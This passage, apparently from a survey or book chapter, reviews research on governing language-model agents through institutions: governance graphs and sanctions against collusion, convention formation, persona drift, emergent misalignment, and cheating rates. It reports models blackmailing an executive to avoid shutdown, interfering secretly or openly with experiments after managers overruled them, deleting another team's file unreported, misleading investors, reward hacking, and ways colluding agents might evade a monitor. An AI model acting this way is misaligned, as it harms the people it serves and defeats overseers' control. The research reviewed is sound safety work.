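AMELI could check messages because they came in fixed forms. Most agents built on language models write to each other in ordinary language, and Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, object that these exchanges have no guaranteed meaning. In their example, someone hoping to avoid a visitor has a personal agent ask the host's agent when the visitor will arrive. The host's agent should answer only if it already has the information, but it might ask the visitor and explain who wants to know. Older agent languages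 had separate messages for asking what an agent already knew and asking it to find out. Dignum and Dignum suggest keeping a traditional agent in charge and using language models for parts of its work. Other researchers have revived the idea of an electronic institution for language models themselves, for example with "governance graphs". A governor could still check that a language-model agent's order has a valid quantity and price, but it would find it much harder to tell whether a friendly note attached to the order is an invitation to fix prices.

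## Institutions tested on language-model agents

An institution might catch price-fixing by watching what agents do in the market after they exchange notes, without understanding the notes. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework of this kind for agents built on language models. The framework would control agents' behavior by changing the incentives for each action, without inspecting the models.

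### The governance graph

Pierucci and colleagues' main device is a governance graph, a public diagram of the states an agent can be in and the ways it can move between them. They describe versions with two, three and four states. In a marketplace where suppliers' agents sell car parts, the four-state version might look like this.

| State | What it means for the agent | How the agent becomes active again |
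|---|---|---|
| Active | Trades freely | |
| Warned | Trades under closer monitoring | Joins a compliance programme |
| Fined | Loses part of its earnings | Earns credit through good conduct |
| Suspended | Can't trade | Goes through a formal procedure |

Each further violation moves the agent down a row. A public rulebook, the "manifest", lists the forbidden conduct. A program called the Oracle compares the agents' actions and messages with the rulebook, and another program, the Controller, imposes the sanctions. Both record their decisions in a log that nobody can edit. The same graph can govern a simple script or a language model, because it reacts only to what agents do. Unlike AMELI's governors, which blocked forbidden messages, a governance graph mostly lets agents break the rules and then penalizes them.

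A complete rule in this system states who it applies to and when, which action it requires, allows or forbids, and what happens if someone breaks it. A prompt telling an agent not to collude lacks the last part. People often follow such instructions anyway, out of guilt or concern for their reputation. Pierucci and colleagues doubt that AI systems have a reliable equivalent, so their institution depends entirely on formal sanctions.

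### What the payoff formula leaves out

The effect of the sanctions is

u′(a) = u(a) − S(a),

where a is the combination of everyone's actions, u(a) is what it is worth to a particular agent, and S(a) is that agent's sanction, which is zero if the agent complies. Suppose an agent earns $100 when everyone complies and $110 if it alone breaks a rule. A sanction of $15 reduces the $110 to $95, so the agent does better by complying. Pierucci and colleagues conclude that compliance becomes every agent's best response once the sanction is larger than the most that any agent could gain by deviating.

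This formula subtracts the whole sanction from every violation, which assumes that the Oracle detects them all. Pierucci and colleagues say that an institution must be able to detect violations, but their formula has no term for how often it does. In a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) add the probability of detection, p, and get the usual deterrence condition. If the Oracle misses half of all violations, the sanction here would have to be at least $20.

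False accusations also weaken a sanction. If the institution wrongly punishes compliant agents with probability f, complying costs them fS on average, so the sanction deters only if

(p − f)S > g,

where g is the gain from breaking the rule. With p at 0.5 and f at 0.2, the sanction in the example would have to be more than $33.

The formula also covers only one agent deviating at a time, whereas collusion takes at least two. Two agents might gain $30 each by breaking a rule together but only $10 each by breaking it alone. A $15 sanction, even if certain, would then stop a single agent but not the pair.

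Pierucci and colleagues say that sanctions can work whatever an agent's internal preferences are. But a fine deters only an agent that minds paying it, so the designers need to know something about the agent's goals, even if only that it was instructed to maximise profit.

### Checking one rulebook instead of every agent

Pierucci and colleagues argue that the advantage of their approach grows with the number of agents. Someone inspecting the agents would have to check each one and each pair, because two agents that behave well separately may collude when they meet. For N agents, this takes N + N(N − 1)/2 checks. An institution needs to check its rulebook only once and then track the states of N agents.

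| Number of agents | Agents and pairs to inspect | States to track under one rulebook |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 10 |
| 100 | 5,050 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 1,000 |

The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison is too favourable to the rulebook. A thousand agents may be copies of three models, which would make them easier to inspect, although copies with different instructions can behave differently. An Oracle looking for collusion has to compare agents with each other, so its work may also grow with the number of pairs.

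More seriously, a rulebook helps only with the harmful acts it covers. Suppose the car-parts marketplace forbids sellers to coordinate prices, and the Oracle monitors prices perfectly. Two agents could still agree to sell thinner brake pads at the usual price. Pierucci and colleagues list "coverage" among the properties designers must verify, but they mean that the graph's states divide behaviour into the right categories. Verifying that the rules cover every harm that capable agents might think of is much harder, and designers may have to do it again whenever the agents gain new abilities.

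Checking a rulebook once would also be enough only if different models responded to it in the same way. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) tested this with a game in which three agents together hold 12 units of resources and must contribute enough to reach a shared target. If they fall short, a rule determines which agents the game eliminates. Elimination represents shutting an agent down or cutting its budget. Chen compared five rules across 228 combinations of resources and targets, keeping everything else the same, and ran 33,924 games with seven models. The table gives the average share of agents eliminated for four of the models and three of the rules.

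| Model | Poorest agent goes after each failed round | Richest agent goes after each failed round | Nobody goes until the end, then everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% | 9% | 41% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71% | 37% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 16% | 29% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 58% | 0% |

Changing only the rule shifted the share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. But the best rule for one model could be the worst for another. Eliminating the richest agent was the best of the five rules for Gemini 3 Pro and the worst for Claude Haiku 4.5. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) found that governance structure affected corruption among agents more than the choice of model did, except that one Qwen model reached maximum corruption under every structure.

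Some of Chen's results held for every model. Eliminating the poorest agent was not clearly the safest rule in any of the 228 situations, so a designer could reject it without knowing which model would be playing. Testing a rulebook once may be enough to exclude some bad rules, but not to choose the best one.

Chen also found a disadvantage of publishing rules, a practice central to the governance graph. When GPT-5.1 agents read that the poorest would be eliminated, they often contributed nothing and let it happen. In single-round games, the poorest agent was eliminated 81% of the time when the rule named it as the loser, and 22% of the time when a rule with the same effect didn't say who would lose. Over three rounds, the second figure rose to 65% because agents worked out the rule from the first elimination. Hiding a dangerous rule therefore protects agents only briefly, and replacing it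 would be better.

### Two firms and two products

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested a governance graph on collusion. Two firms, each run by a language model, sold the same two products. In each round, the firms chose how much of each product to make, and a product's price fell as their combined output of it rose. Economists call this Cournot competition. Each firm was prompted to maximise its long-run profit. The firms couldn't talk to each other, but they saw the results of earlier rounds and kept notes on their plans.

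The experiment copied a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, in which language models divided such a market between them without being told to collude. In one version, each firm could make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and each firm had a different cheaper product. These costs and the study's demand curve, where the price is $100 minus half the total output, show why dividing the market is tempting.

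| | Both firms compete in both products | Each firm makes only its cheaper product |
|---|---|---|
| Total output of each product | 73 | 60 |
| Price | $63 | $70 |
| Profit per firm in each round | $1,444 | $1,800 |

Each firm gains $356 a round if both give up the product that costs them more, and customers pay $7 more per unit.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared firms under three conditions. Some had no rules. Others had prompts that prohibited collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that someone might be monitoring them. The rest were subject to a governance graph with warnings, fines and suspension. The Oracle, a fixed program, checked for four signs of collusion: firms changing their output in step, output patterns that stopped varying, markets dominated by one firm, and firms that specialised in one product. Fines started at 35% of a round's profit and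 rose to 75% and then 100%. Every round, each firm was told its own state, the other firm's state and how to recover.

A 35% fine on a profit of $1,800 costs a firm $630. Under the deterrence condition, this fine would outweigh the $356 gain in a single round only if the chance of being fined were above 56%. At the 100% rate, a 20% chance would be enough.

The researchers rated each run from 0 (no collusion) to 4 (severe) by comparing the firms' specialisation and market shares with what they would be under competition. They measured concentration by adding up the squares of the firms' market shares. In the example above, this gives 0.54 under competition and 1 if each firm has a product to itself, an increase of 86%. Any increase above 80% counted as severe.

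The experiments used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash to run two firms. The same model ran both firms in three of the six configurations, and different models ran them in the other three. Each configuration had 15 runs per condition, for a total of 90 runs per condition.

| | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
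| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The enforced rules reduced the average rating in all six configurations. The written prohibition had no reliable effect. Under the prohibition, the average rating fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini.

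The improvement is large, but reading the rules was not enough to make the firms comply. The Controller imposed at least one sanction in 81 of the 90 runs, with a total of 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The first sanction typically took effect around the fifth round. One firm run by GPT-5 Mini had paid $3,028 in fines by round 25 and still had no recent rounds of good conduct. An observer who knew the rules could therefore have predicted that severe collusion would be rare over a whole run, but not that a particular firm would behave well in the next round.

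The result also depends on how the researchers measured collusion. Two of the Oracle's four signs of collusion, concentration and specialisation, also determine the rating, so firms that learn to avoid fines will get better ratings almost automatically, whether or not customers benefit. Total profit fell by 16%, which suggests customers did benefit, but the fines may account for part of the fall.

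The enforced rules also gave firms more information than the written prohibition. A firm under review learned that its conduct had raised concerns and that it should diversify across products. A fourth condition with the same notices but no fines would have shown how much the penalties added. The researchers also tuned the sanctions in earlier trials on the same kind of market before fixing them for the final runs, while they used a single fixed text for the prohibition.

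Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that their two-firm market leaves out contracts, private information and new competitors, and that agents may learn to stay just inside fixed thresholds. They want to test the system with more firms and with firms that can talk to each other. These would be harder tests of the Oracle, because firms that can plan together might take turns dominating each product so that none of them looks specialised for long.

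### When a written rule is enough

Another experiment had the opposite result for written rules. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) gave an agent at one organisation a restricted file and a task that needed a specialist. The agent could use a specialist inside the organisation or send the file to one outside, which was forbidden without approval. The outside specialist was worth 10 points. The inside one was worth 10, 8, 5 or 2, so that obeying the rule could become less attractive. An agent that asked for approval could use the outside specialist but earned 9 points instead of 10.

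Agents that didn't know about the restriction broke it in 46 of 384 tasks, and more often when the inside specialist was worth less. A short statement of the rule reduced violations to 27. A detailed statement reduced them to zero, and no agent tried to break the rule. The detailed statement explained that summarising, translating or relabelling a file doesn't lift the restriction, and told agents to use the inside specialist or ask for approval. Adding the file's original permissions to this text raised violations from zero to seven.

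The difference from the market experiment probably has a lot to do with how much agents had to give up to obey each rule. An agent with the restricted file could obey and still earn 9 points out of 10. A firm that obeyed the ban on dividing the market would lose about a fifth of its profit in the example, and the same prompt included an instruction to maximise profit. The file rule also specified which actions were allowed, whereas the firms had to decide how much specialisation counted as dividing the market. If this explanation is right, a clear written rule can be enough when agents have an acceptable alternative, and enforcement matters more when obeying means giving up a lot.

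Abdullah X also tested programs that blocked forbidden actions, much as AMELI's governors did. The best one allowed no violations, the same result as the detailed rule, but it had to stop attempts in 51 tasks. In 44 of these, the agent then found a permitted way to finish. Another program relied on information that agents could change, and some violations got through. A blocking program can still stop a model that ignores written instructions, so an institution that doesn't know which models will join has good reason to use both written rules and blocking programs.

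These tasks were small and artificial, and only one agent in each made decisions. Even zero violations in 384 tasks is compatible with a true violation rate of almost 1%.

Neither experiment compares rules with training, although Pierucci and colleagues present institutions partly as an answer to the limits of training. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that their written prohibition is only text in a prompt, unlike Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which trains a model on written principles. Chen also used models as released. A direct comparison would test the same model with and without extra training against collusion, and each version with and without sanctions.

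Pierucci and colleagues suggest combining the two by training models on the records of agents that complied with an institution. The resulting models might behave well even where nobody enforces the rules. But if the Oracle missed some violations, the records would include them as examples of good conduct.

### Damaging the agents and keeping the rules

Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, asked how much an institution's reliability depends on the agents in it. They built a simulated settlement whose five inhabitants draw water and mine and haul ore. Whenever an inhabitant tries to do something, the settlement's institution compares the attempt with the actual state of the simulated world. It either enters the act in a permanent ledger or refuses it and gives a reason. The researchers kept these rules fixed while they damaged, restarted, replaced or misinformed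 the inhabitants, and checked five properties they had chosen beforehand:

1. The settlement has a single accepted history.
2. The institution refuses every invalid act and gives a specific reason.
3. An inhabitant's duties can be recovered from the institution's records alone.
4. The institution never accepts the same piece of work twice.
5. The institution never accepts a false claim that a duty is complete.

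All five held in every run, although the inhabitants' behaviour changed enormously.

| What the researchers did | What happened |
|---|---|
| Removed the filter on which observations inhabitants store as beliefs | Stored beliefs rose from about 800 to 44,000, and accepted acts fell from 16.7 to 5.7 a week |
| Stopped the inhabitants' programs in the middle of a task and restarted them | The inhabitants recovered their duties from the records, and the first accepted act came 20 simulated minutes after the stop |
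| Replaced the original programs with a language model | Accepted acts in a quiet week rose from 16–18 to 321–429, and all 2,581 claims of completed duties were true |
| Told inhabitants about a load of ore that didn't exist | Those who trusted the source made about 900 useless attempts per run, and those who distrusted it made none |

The institution refused all 5,455 attempts that the false report led to, but the inhabitants who believed the report kept acting on it all week. An institution of this kind can keep a false order for brake pads out of a garage's accounts, but it can't make the agent do anything useful instead.

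Only the replacements used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. The original inhabitants were simpler programs that always did the same thing in the same circumstances, so the collapse in useful work and the response to false information are results about those programs. The replacements handled refusals better, stopping after one to three tries when another inhabitant had reserved something they needed, while the original programs tried about 40 times.

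The settlement's designers programmed it to refuse invalid acts, so its refusals may seem to show little. Marsden and colleagues reply that designers also build databases to keep records consistent, and it is still worth testing whether they do so under stress. This is a fair answer for tests that involved real stress, such as the 5,455 attempts. It doesn't apply to false claims of completed work, because the language model made none for the institution to reject. Nor does it apply to the runs where the researchers removed parts of the original programs, because nobody attempted an invalid act in any of them.

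More importantly, Marsden and colleagues also say that they never gave a capable agent a reason to look for a way around the rules. Confused agents repeat the same invalid request, which is easy to refuse, while an agent trying to cheat might look for a request that the institution would accept by mistake. The study also covers only one simulated world and one language model, with three runs in each condition that changed the inhabitants.

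A separate set of experiments kept the inhabitants fixed and changed how a tribunal judged the causes of mine collapses. Saboteurs had secretly weakened some of the mine's supports. The tribunal looked more closely at a collapse if the warning signs had appeared suddenly, but it could tell this only if the records included earlier readings. It blamed an innocent cause or person in 44 of 107 cases of sabotage without those readings, and in four with them.

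When the researchers then removed half of the earlier readings, mistaken verdicts rose from 4 to 39 out of 102 cases. The tribunal reached as many verdicts as before, and its routine checks flagged nothing. False accusations like these weaken a sanction in the extended formula above, and an institution that counted only resolved cases could miss the problem.

The tribunal could also use the inhabitants' beliefs. When it had no physical evidence and relied on those beliefs, it gave a mistaken verdict in 60 of 102 cases. Without access to them, it left every case unexplained. None of the inhabitants had seen the sabotage, so they mostly believed in causes such as poor maintenance. When the researchers added a truthful eyewitness, the tribunal made more correct identifications with access to beliefs than without it in 9 of 11 matched sets of runs. Agents' beliefs were useful to the tribunal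 only when the agents had been in a position to know what happened.

### Principles for designing institutions

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes seven principles drawn from research on how people govern shared resources, produce knowledge and run organisations. It illustrates them with examples from a scientific journal whose authors and reviewers are AI agents.

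| Principle | How a journal might apply it |
|---|---|
| Those who benefit must contribute | Operators earn the right to submit papers by reviewing others |
| Authority must be accountable and open to challenge | Editors keep their posts by performing well, and authors can appeal |
| Separate tasks that call for different judgements | Reviewers decide whether a finding is sound, and others decide how much attention it deserves |
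| Keep judgements independent | Reviewers come from different operators and model families, and record their views before seeing each other's |
| Reward criticism and correction | Agents get credit for replicating results and finding errors |
| People set the goals | People choose research priorities, and agents choose their methods |
| Keep revising the rules | The journal compares different rules and changes those that don't work |

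It is harder to make AI agents' judgments independent of one another than people's. Five reviewers built on the same model may all make the same mistake, so their agreement adds little evidence. An institution that used several copies of one model to watch other agents would have the same problem.

Törnberg also explains why sanctions and reputations may work poorly on the agents themselves. An operator can copy an agent, replace it or run it under a new name, which makes suspension a very weak penalty. Törnberg therefore places responsibility on the people or organisations that operate agents, and proposes keeping records of which model did what. This gives the sanction in the payoff formula a clearer meaning, since an operator has money and a reputation to lose. This approach works only if the institution can identify the operator and the operator can control the agent well enough to respond.

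Törnberg treats these proposals as hypotheses to test. Researchers could give identical groups of agents the same tasks and resources under different rules, which they can't do with human societies. They would measure separately how much a group achieves and whether it keeps to the goals that people set. For example, a rule that makes agents review more papers might produce careless reviews or deals to approve each other's work. Törnberg runs an experimental journal for AI agents, MoltJournal, that applies five of the principles, but the article reports no results from it.

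Other researchers agree that institutions are needed but start from different theories. In the workshop poster *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Huang, Truong and colleagues argue that agents that behave well individually can still exhaust a shared resource, such as computing power, as fishing boats can empty a lake of fish.

Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, derives sixteen kinds of institution from the sociologist Talcott Parsons's account of what every society needs, and divides them into 64 functions. Ruan looked for these functions in OpenClaw, a network of independently run AI agents, and found at most 19% of them. The figure depends heavily on Parsons's theory, since a network of agents may not need everything that a human society does. Ruan concedes that agents that have learned to deceive will try to get around institutions,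 and so wants enforcement to rely on cryptography and economic penalties instead of the agents' willingness to comply.

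## How steadily AI agents keep to roles, norms and incentives

Rules make people predictable partly because people resemble one another in their needs, upbringing and fears. AI agents may be predictable for other reasons, or only in some respects. Conventions are the easiest test of whether agents follow rules, because an agent gives up nothing by following a convention.

### Populations that agree on a name

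*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested language models with a "naming game", which resembles the driving game but has more players and more options. In each game, two of 24 agents each chose a letter from the same list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt included its last five games and an instruction to maximise its own points, but no information about who its partner was or that it belonged to a population.

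With each of the four models in the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama, the whole population settled on a single letter. Three of the models got there within 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters. An observer could have predicted this from the rules of the game and the agents' simple habits. In one version with two letters, agents almost always kept their letter if it matched their first partner's and switched if it didn't.

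It was harder to predict which letter the agents would settle on. When agents running Llama 3.1 had to choose between Q and M, 50.8% chose M in their first game, which is not statistically different from chance. By the third game they favoured M, because they didn't treat the two letters alike. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Agents then had more successful games with M, which made them even more likely to choose it. Testing the agents one at a time, before they had any history, would not have revealed this preference.

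Copies of one model also have an advantage over strangers because they probably all extend a precedent in the same way, whereas different models may not. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) mixed models from seven families in naming games and found that the stronger model's convention took over. Larger models stuck more firmly to whatever most of their remembered partners had chosen. To predict the convention in a mixed market, an observer would need to know which models were trading there.

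Ashery and colleagues also tried to overturn established conventions by adding committed agents that always gave the other letter. In similar experiments with people, a minority of about 25% was enough. Among the models, the necessary share ranged from 2% for Llama 3 to 67% for Llama 2, depending partly on which letter the population had started with. Llama 3.1 populations that had agreed on the weaker letter abandoned it without committed agents.

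Newer models also differ from people and from each other. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) covers twelve models and estimates a tipping point for seven. Two tipped when 20% of the population was committed and five needed 30% or more, so none fell within the human range of 21–25%. Two other models kept their convention at every share tested, and another two never formed one. A convention among AI agents may therefore predict their behaviour well until someone tries to change it. If suppliers' agents had settled on what "delivery by Friday" means, two hostile agents in a hundred might change its meaning in one market, while sixty might fail to do so in another.

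### An assistant by training

A language model's most general role is that of a helpful assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model acquires this role. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, which lets it continue the words of many characters. They then train it on sample conversations, reward answers that people prefer, and may also train it on written principles. The model becomes good at predicting what a helpful, honest and harmless assistant would say.

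The model can still play the other characters. The role of assistant is also less clearly defined than that of mechanic or judge. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises an argument by the blogger Nostalgebraist that the assistant is an underspecified fictional character, which models fill in from miscellaneous patterns in their training. Stotts held that people in a role copy at least some of what their predecessors did, but the first AI assistants had no predecessors to copy.

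Lu and colleagues measured how firmly three open models keep to the assistant role. They recorded each model's internal activity while it answered 240 questions as itself and as 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost. They then subtracted the average activity for the characters from the average for the assistant to get a direction they called the "assistant axis". A model's position along this axis shows how much its internal activity resembles the assistant's.

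They then ran 100 simulated conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant in conversations about coding or writing, but moved away from it when the user was in emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. The models therefore seem to have moved more in response to what the user had just said than through gradual drift.

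Leaving the assistant role doesn't always lead to harm. A model playing an angel was about as far along the axis from the assistant as one playing a demon, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Overall, distance from the assistant correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often the model answered harmful questions. A user can also give the model a new role on purpose. When Lu and colleagues used prompts that assigned characters likely to help with harmful requests, the models gave harmful answers 65–89% of the time, compared with 0.5–4.5% without the prompts.

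Lu and colleagues held models closer to their role by setting a minimum position on the axis. If the minimum is 5, the program adds 2 when the model's activity measures 3 and does nothing when it measures 7. This reduced harmful answers to such prompts by nearly 60% in two models, with no overall loss on tests of ability. They conclude that training "only loosely tethers" a model to the assistant role.

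Their finding that coding keeps models in role may hold only for short conversations. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports the opposite result for 23 models in coding sessions with thousands of steps. Models began to break required formats and produce longer and longer output. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Li and colleagues had already observed drift within eight rounds of ordinary conversation in 2024 and suggested that a model's original instructions have less influence as the text after them grows.

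How steadily an AI agent keeps to its role may depend on both the length of the conversation and its subject. If either matters, a garage that runs an ordering agent for weeks would find the agent's first day a poor guide to its twentieth. Mechanics also get tired and bored, but they don't usually forget their role.

### Narrow lessons with broad effects

A new conversation removes the effects of drift, but further training changes the model itself. Companies often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples from their own business. Training on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, sometimes makes a model behave badly on unrelated tasks, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) credits Betley and colleagues with the finding and describes a similar case, in which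 the share of Llama 3.3's answers that counted as misaligned rose from zero to 40.7% after training on risky financial advice.

This has no close parallel in human jobs. A mechanic who learns to overcharge for tyres may become less honest in general, but customers wouldn't expect the mechanic to start giving dangerous medical advice. Someone who knew only the agent's role, or even its role and its original model, could miss the change.

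*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that the effect appeared consistently in only two of twelve open models, both very large, and that larger models generally showed more of it. Stopping the training early prevented it in most cases while keeping over 90% of what the model had learned about its task. Llama 3.3 is much smaller than the two affected models, so a model may escape the effect in most tests and still show it after training on one particular set of examples. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the bad behaviour also varied between questions, so an owner who checks a retrained agent with a few questions could easily miss it.

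One explanation is that the training strengthens a bad character the model could already play. This would account for the breadth of the effect, since changing a character trait changes many actions at once. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this with experiments. It links a component of a model's internal activity to such a character. Removing that component throughout the narrow training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to an untouched model made that model broadly misaligned.

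These experiments are good evidence of a cause in the models they used, but the general explanation is still in dispute. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes rival accounts, some of which stress the intent implied by the training examples and others the training process itself. It also warns that some remedies only hide the problem, because the treated models pass standard tests but still misbehave when something in the context triggers it.

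### An office job and a threat

In 2025 the AI developer Anthropic tested whether models would keep doing their assigned job when this threatened them or their goals. The researchers gave 16 models from several developers a role in a fictional company and access to its email. In the best-known scenario, which VentureBeat describes, the model learned that it would be shut down at 5 p.m. and that an executive was having an affair. It could keep doing its job or blackmail the executive over the affair. In other versions, the company's new plans conflicted with the goal it had given the model.

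Among the models tested, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79% (Fortune, 2025). Nobody would have predicted this from the job of managing a company's email. Telling the models not to do such things reduced the harmful behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

The scenario was highly artificial. The researchers put the threat and the means of blackmail in the same inbox and left the model few other ways to protect itself. The tests were simulations with fictional people, and Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no similar case in real use. The results show that many models could abandon their role under pressure, but not how often they would do so in real use.

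In a follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer models. Anthropic had since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, so the researchers looked for other failures. In one scenario, the model worked as a research assistant at an AI company and had objected to an experiment that its managers then approved. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. The table shows five of them.

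| Model | Runs in which it secretly interfered | Runs in which it interfered openly, without permission |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 |

None of the ten models other than Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly in any of their 200 runs. Secrecy matters to an institution because a manager who knows that an agent has stopped the work can overrule it. But all the models sometimes exceeded their authority, and some did so in more than half of their runs.

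Twenty runs give only a rough estimate. By the method Lynch and colleagues used, 11 runs out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 34% to 74%, and none out of 20 with a rate as high as 16%. The researchers were also looking for scenarios that would produce bad behaviour, and they developed this one mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Other models might behave worse in a scenario developed against them.

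In another of their scenarios, GPT-5.5 behaved very differently from run to run in the same role. It worked as an assistant to the founder of a company that was closing down. He had paid himself $35,000 of the company's money. In one run, the model sent misleading notices to the investors and removed the payment from a file, but refused to rewrite the minutes of a board meeting. In another, it refused to send the notices. In a third, it sent them, then discovered stronger evidence of fraud, reported the founder to a lawyer and warned the investors after he had told it to stop. Different human assistants might do any of these things, but we wouldn't expect one person to do all three in nearly the same situation.

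### The same tasks and very different cheating rates

These scenarios put a model's role in conflict with something else, but most work involves a more ordinary norm, which is to do the job properly and not just make it look done. Breaking this norm by fooling whatever checks the work is called reward hacking. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often 20 models do this in the same 25 scenarios. Gray Swan also counts cases in which an agent oversteps a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space on a shared system. It deleted a large file another team was using and finished without reporting it.

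The last column of the table shows the probability that each model would cheat at least once in ten tasks. If a model cheats at an average rate c, and each task is a random pick from scenarios like these, this probability is 1 − (1 − c)¹⁰.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Chance of cheating at least once in ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 57% |
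| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 78% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 87% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | Over 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Over 99% |

Barker found that the behaviour of children in Kansas varied more between places than between children. Gray Swan gave AI agents the same scenarios, and the highest cheating rate was still nearly 80 times the lowest. An agent's role predicts what it will work on much better than whether it will respect the limits of the job. Someone who knows only that an agent's job is to tidy a shared system can predict that it will try to free up space, but not whether it is likely to cheat.

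Knowing the developer helps only a little, so an observer needs to know the exact model. Google's models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%, and even two recent Anthropic models differed by a factor of three. The observer is still predicting a stranger from a type, as Schutz's letter writer does with postal workers, without looking inside the agent. But here the type is a product rather than a social position. People learn about postal workers over a lifetime, while a developer can replace a model in a few months, and the old model's record may be a poor guide to the new one.

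The rates are less precise than they look. Faisal reports an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%. The difference between 4% and 6% is therefore too small a reason for a garage to choose one model over another, but a score of 50% would be a good reason to avoid a model. Gray Swan also designs its scenarios so that an agent can cheat, so the rates will probably be lower in work that offers fewer opportunities to do so.

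Knowing the rules doesn't guarantee that a model will follow them. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from cybersecurity tests in which it counted any action that broke the rules or went beyond the task as cheating. It hadn't prompted the models to cheat. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives cheating rates for the five models, ranging from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4. AISI considers these figures minimums because the program it used to detect cheating may have missed some cases.

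Some models showed that they understood the rule. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but treated its own actions as acceptable exceptions. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when researchers questioned the models afterwards, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. That same month, OpenAI agents in another cybersecurity test exceeded their limits and attacked an outside company.

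### What agents learn from other agents' cheating

Bicchieri's account of norms suggests that an agent's behaviour might depend on what it sees others do and on whether they seem to approve. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested both with 20,111 agents running six models. The agents worked in teams and could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When they knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% cheated if they had seen a cheat accepted.

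Disapproval often failed to stop agents from cheating. When Vaid changed only the label on the cheat, most agents copied it if it was labelled "rejected", and nearly all did if it was labelled "accepted". When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In Bicchieri's terms, seeing what others did seems to have mattered more than learning that it was against the rules.

A simpler explanation is that the agents learned a trick, since seeing an accepted cheat can teach an agent how to cheat as well as that cheating is tolerated. But agents that had seen one also cheated more on a new problem with an empty record (70%, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier submissions). So they had learned something more general than the answer to one problem, though it might have been a technique rather than a norm.

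Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This is a problem for institutions that keep public records of violations, like the log in Pierucci and colleagues' framework, because agents might learn to cheat by reading detailed entries. Institutions could avoid this by publishing the rule and the penalty but not how the agent broke the rule.

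### Shared pools and penalties

An agent that cheats on a task may be following its incentives. Economists use the public-goods game to test whether people follow theirs. For example, four players each have 100 points and must either keep them or put them into a shared pool, which the organiser doubles and divides equally.

| | Player who contributes gets | Player who keeps the points gets |
|---|---|---|
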